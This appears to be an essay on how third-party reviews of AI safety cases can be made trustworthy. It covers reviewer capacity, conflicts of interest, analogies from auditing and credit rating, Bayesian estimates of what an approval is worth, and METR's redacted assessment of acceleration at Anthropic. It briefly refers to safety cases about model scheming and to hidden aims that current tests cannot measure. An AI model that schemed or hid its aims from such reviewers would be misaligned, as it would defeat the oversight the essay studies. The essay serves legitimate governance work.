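In a memo quoted by aidatumpoint, OpenAI's chief research officer says the company is training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles "have come down greatly". To handle frequent updates, OpenAI's 2025 framework uses automated tests of every version, backed by occasional in-depth reviews. Automated tests can quickly show that a score has changed, but not whether the argument based on it still holds.

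Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. If five developers each released one model a month, reviewing a case of that size for every model would take 20 full-time people. Covering five kinds of risk would take 100. Assuming, for illustration, that each person costs $250,000 a year, the total would be $25 million a year, excluding testing. That is more than CAISI's present budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million and the Associated Press at $10 million, but well within the $100 million a year or more that Sexton recommends.

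Reviewers need time to question the developer, wait for answers and sometimes run new experiments, and adding people does not make an experiment finish sooner. They could save time by reviewing only what has changed since the last approved case. To stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, they should compare each model with the last one that had a full review, not with its immediate predecessor.

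A deadline would help developers plan, but the law also has to say what happens if the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked regulator will let models through without reading their safety cases, but if it counts as refusal, understaffing will block deployment. For models above a danger threshold, refusal is the safer default, provided that the developer can take the delay to an appeal panel.

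If reviewers still can't keep up, developers can release fewer models. Mowshowitz thought the release cycle had become too fast and suggested that Anthropic, which he believed was ahead, hold back its larger models until the end of 2026 unless a competitor caught up. A regulator could slow releases across all developers, so that none would fear falling behind by waiting.

### Does the person who signs understand the case?

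Speed also affects the people who make the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. People usually had to understand a system to write a good case for it, but now they work under more time pressure, and AI can produce a document that reads well even if nobody has thought it through.

Their proposal has two parts. The first is a shared document, the Understanding Basis, which sets out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It asks four questions, illustrated here with the toxin case:

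| Question | In the toxin case |
|---|---|
| Does the argument hold together? | Do the two sub-claims cover every form of serious help? |
| Does it rest on evidence? | Where do the 31% and the volunteer trial come from? |
| Are its simplifications close enough to the truth? | Is it fair to treat all amateurs as equally skilled? |
| Does it fit with what others have found? | Have other laboratories measured similar models and got different results? |

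The second part, the Personal Understanding Statement, is the decision-maker's short case that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and how it is framed. Framing matters because a board that hears only "release now or never" may not consider a limited release. For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. In the toxin case, an assessor might ask what would follow if a copy of the model trained to do its best scored 60%. A director who understood the argument would answer that the first sub-claim, and therefore the top claim, had lost its support.

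Decision-makers can rely on experts for some things if they can justify doing so. Under the method, even a feeling of unease is a reason to look for a defeater.

The researchers tried the method on the robotics example and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. They report that they could apply it to both and that it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves, so there is no evidence yet that executives who pass the tests make better decisions.

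The method would also take time from very busy people. An executive could ask an assistant or a chatbot to write the statement, so an assessor should ask the questions in person. Even a short version would be worth trying with the three people at OpenAI who can veto a training run, since an assessor could ask one of them to explain the dissenting report before voting. However, the method would not have helped in every case. The executives who put the release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings may have understood those warnings well.

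## When is an approval worth believing?

Most people who rely on an approval never read the safety case behind it. A hospital that buys an AI system, or a member of Congress who hears about one, learns only that a reviewer approved it. How much the approval should reassure them depends on how often that reviewer would approve an unsafe system.

Suppose that 90% of the systems developers submit are safe enough, and that a strict reviewer approves 95% of those and 20% of the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that an approved system is safe:

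P(safe | approved) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.855 / 0.875 ≈ 97.7%

If a lenient reviewer approves 80% of the unsafe systems instead, the result is 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 91.4%, hardly more than the 90% the reader started with. For 1,000 systems, the numbers are:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems approved | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
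| Approved systems that are unsafe | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Refused systems that are unsafe | 64% | 31% |

A reviewer's strictness matters more when submitted systems are less likely to be safe. If only half were safe, approval by the strict reviewer would raise confidence from 50% to 83%, but approval by the lenient one would raise it to just 54%. Wrongly refusing safe systems has much less effect on the reliability of an approval. If the strict reviewer approved only 70% of safe systems, an approved system would still have a 96.9% chance of being safe.

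To judge an approval, a reader mainly needs to know how often the reviewer would refuse an unsafe system. Reviewers of AI systems don't seem to publish this figure, and they could not calculate it from their past decisions without knowing which systems were unsafe. Testing reviewers on practice safety cases with planted flaws could provide an estimate. Until someone does that, a reader has to consider what might make a reviewer lenient. Research from other industries suggests that it matters who chooses the reviewer and who pays them.

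### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator required many factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report the results. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size and ran the experiment for two years. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they made several changes:

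- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false passing reading would look plausible.

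A clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Only 41% of plants complied, but 93% passed. Even if every compliant plant passed, only 41 of every 93 passes would be correct, or 44%. A clean report therefore raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%.

With the changes, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's incentives were the problem and that dishonest auditors did not need to be replaced.

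The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Those polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could shut down serious offenders. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each change mattered, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Measurements are also easier to repeat for pollution than for AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has hidden aims.

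### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to please those companies.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from the two main agencies, which began charging issuers at different times. Moody's started in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's made the change, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The timing is hard to explain without the change in who paid, although this was not a randomised experiment.

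The consequences were much worse in the market for mortgage securities, investments backed by large numbers of home loans. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) states that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received the top rating that year. Investors had taken that rating to mean that repayment was nearly certain.

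Payment was only part of the reason. The agencies also used models that greatly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the country, and many banks and investors made the same mistake. The Gujarat auditors could have found the truth by measuring honestly, but an independent rating agency using the same model would still have been wrong. Similarly, an AI assessor might soften a finding to keep a client, or it might honestly share the developer's mistaken belief about what a test measures. Changing who pays would help only with the first problem.

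### Who pays for AI assessments?

METR comes closest to the Gujarat ideal on payment. It is funded by donations and states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so its salaries don't depend on AI companies. It does accept access to models and free use of them, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

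Donations can also bias a reviewer, because donors to an organisation that studies AI catastrophes may be more likely to give again if it finds something alarming. This would tend to make METR too strict, which is less dangerous than being too lenient when reviewing safety cases, but a reader should bear it in mind when METR issues a warning.

Apollo Research also started out on philanthropic grants, in 2023. That matters less for its current assessment of OpenAI than whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, and how much of Apollo's income comes from OpenAI. Apollo could state this in a line in each report, as METR does.

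Commercial assessors can have business ties to the developer they evaluate or to its competitors. Anthropic's evaluators include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but the partnership gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, even if Anthropic pays nothing for the evaluation. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has an unusual conflict in the other direction, because it studies the inside of OpenAI's models and is partly owned by OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

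Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. But according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which a ban on owning shares doesn't prevent. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

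Job prospects are another source of conflicts of interest. While METR was studying Anthropic in autumn 2026, one member of its team was discussing a role there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the person a job, which they declined, and that a colleague without this conflict checked their work. METR disclosed all of this, but the field is small and AI companies pay well, so evaluators who never apply for such a job may still have one in mind when they write.

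The Hugging Face investigation showed that an unpaid evaluator still depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny notes that METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. This dependence may put more pressure on an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models than a fee would.

### Is some closeness unavoidable?

Developers can fairly reply that nobody can assess a frontier model from a distance. They employ most of the people who understand these systems, and much of the evidence exists only on their computers. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Its team worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who, in METR's view, knew more than anyone about measuring how AI speeds up research. The team's understanding of what might slow future progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. With less contact, it might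 have published an earlier, less accurate account.

But the auditors in the Gujarat experiment also had to go inside the plants, and they still needed the staff to show them where to measure. The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone repeated the measurements. The need for expertise justifies long conversations with a developer's engineers, but it does not explain why the developer should also choose the reviewer.

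Random assignment would be difficult for now because only a handful of AI evaluators are qualified, and some already work with several developers. Central payment would be easier. Governments could charge every frontier developer a fee and spend some of the money on outside assessments. Britain's offshore and nuclear regulators already charge fees to cover their own costs. A second assessor could also repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, which would make leniency riskier even if developers still chose the first assessor.

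### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

Readers may have to trust a reviewer a great deal even if it takes no money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of this is due to AI. The report bears on how long an approval should last, though it isn't one itself. DeepMind expected its safety case on scheming to hold for about four months. If its models began improving twice as fast, they would make the same progress in two months.

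The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team had sole control over its methods and conclusions but worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, so the models' scores came from Anthropic.

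Anthropic also declined a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have been particularly useful to readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic's safety work was keeping pace with its work on capabilities.

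The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's best score on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty was distributed, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be noticeable.

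METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Scores that were too low would make the acceleration look larger than it was. In the invented example, if the earlier rate had been 13.5 points a year instead of 10, the same later rate would give an acceleration of 1.4. The newest models also do so well on many of the benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement.

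The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data also included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Someone outside the company who followed only public releases would have seen a slower trend.

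After weighing benchmarks and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. They thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

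In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Staff had put little effort into them, and a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the result.

### How does this compare with Anthropic's own figures?

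Anthropic had published several estimates of its own in the months before.

| Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private version of that report | Just under 2, and possibly above it |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, November | 1.9 |
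| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It was a minimum, so it does not contradict METR's estimate. But a reader who remembered "1.5" would have been surprised to see "about 2" six weeks later.

Anthropic's and METR's numbers measure different things. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without help from AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress with its earlier pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying it by 2 / 1.2, or roughly 1.7. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not yet doubled its speed, even if its overall pace had doubled.

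METR was more critical after reading both the public and private versions of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

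The public version left out an important doubt, though it was not false. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission, and the public did not learn about it for nearly twelve weeks. If a decision to release a model had depended on the August report, METR's correction would have come too late.

### What did Anthropic remove?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. It also published a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details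 of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is serious because, if Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could increase those risks.

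However, the argument does not apply equally to every reader. A government official with a security clearance could read the full report without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that there would have been no report without some redaction, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena might make other companies less willing to let evaluators in. A state assessment body could avoid that problem by agreeing in advance that it will read the complete version.

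METR says in its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit it together. This uncertainty makes the redactions more important, because other specialists might have reached a different conclusion from METR's if they had been able to see the evidence.

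### What can a reader infer from a redacted report?

The benchmark results alone are weak evidence that the pace of progress has doubled, because some reasonable analyses give an acceleration factor of only 1.1 or 1.4. Readers who accept METR's figure of about 2 are therefore partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. By Bayes' rule, the strength of METR's report as evidence depends on how likely METR would have been to report a doubling if there had been none.

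This seems unlikely. Anthropic did not pay METR and could not change its conclusions. METR also admitted that its team disagreed, and published alternative estimates that made its headline look less certain. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. People usually need stronger evidence to abandon an expectation than to confirm it, so the team's change of mind suggests that the hidden evidence was fairly persuasive.

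Anthropic's willingness to let the report be published is not much evidence of anything, because the company had reasons both to want this result and to avoid it. The report embarrassed Anthropic, since its chief executive had called for a slower pace of progress in the middle of METR's assessment. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast.

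A shared mistake seems a more realistic danger than dishonesty. Anthropic supplied the test scores, the internal estimates and much of the explanation of what they meant. If it misunderstood its own data, METR could easily have made the same mistake. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this is much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations because both sides worked from the same records.

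Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has roughly doubled, and that METR would be four times as likely to report a doubling if it had happened as if it hadn't. After reading METR's report of a doubling, they should be 80% confident that it happened. A reader who worries more about shared mistakes might use a ratio of two and end up at 67%. Both should be much less confident in METR's finding that there was no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, because METR itself said it was not confident in this finding and Anthropic removed the details that would have let anyone else judge it.

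The acceptable amount of redaction also depends on the reviewer's conclusion. METR's report was mainly a warning. If it is wrong, people may prepare for dangers too early. If a reviewer wrongly declared a model safe and the developer had redacted most of the evidence, the developer could release a dangerous system. A redacted warning can therefore be worth acting on even when an equally redacted approval would not be, at least until a second reviewer, whom the developer did not choose, had read the full version.

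### What would make an approval informative?

A public record of refusals would help readers judge how strict a reviewer is. In the first example, the strict reviewer refuses 12.5% of all submissions and the lenient one 6.5%. The strict reviewer would approve 40 systems in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so a reviewer with that record is probably lenient or has been sent unusually safe systems. Five approvals in a row are weak evidence of leniency, since the strict reviewer would give them 51% of the time. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk in all five of its published reviews of the company's risk reports. That record is no reason to think METR is lenient, especially since some of the reviews covered the same models.

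The record has to include reviews that never led to a published report. Suppose developers suppress half of the strict reviewer's refusals, and 10% of approvals go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled product. If a reader knows a review took place but never sees a result, the chance that the system is unsafe rises from 10% to 28%. If nobody announced the review, the reader doesn't know that anything is missing. Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Assessors could register each review when they sign the agreement, listing the model, the question and the expected finish date.

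Published dissent is informative because a reviewer who only wanted to please the developer would leave it out. In its May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. This was more useful than a simple yes because readers learned not to rely on that argument the next time. It also matters how many reviewers disagreed, since "most" of METR's team could mean all but one person or a bare majority. If a panel publishes its votes, with a paragraph from each dissenter, readers can see how close the decision was.

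When a developer redacts evidence, the reviewer should tell readers what kind of information it was, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether it made the reviewer more or less worried. The reviewer can often disclose that last point without giving away any secret. METR already does some of this. In its updated review of the February report, METR tried to mark each place where it had relied on non-public evidence, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. Someone should examine that, and an official could do it without repeating the technical review.

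A track record would be the most direct evidence of a reviewer's judgement, but it takes time to build. In the first example, 2.3% of the systems that the strict reviewer approves are unsafe, against 8.6% for the lenient one. Even if every unsafe system were eventually exposed, the strict reviewer would have a 63% chance of a perfect record after 20 approvals and the lenient one a 17% chance. The strict reviewer would therefore be less than four times as likely to have a perfect record. In practice, a perfect record would be weaker evidence than this, because an unsafe system may go years without causing a disaster.

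Reviewers can build a record faster by making smaller, checkable predictions. Along with its approval, a reviewer could give the probability that users will find a serious jailbreak within three months, or that a later version will cross a stated capability threshold before the approval expires. After a few dozen such predictions, readers could see whether events to which the reviewer gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. METR has in effect already made one such prediction, by saying that it saw no significant bottleneck to Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. By November 2027, someone should be able to check whether a bottleneck appeared, if Anthropic allows it.
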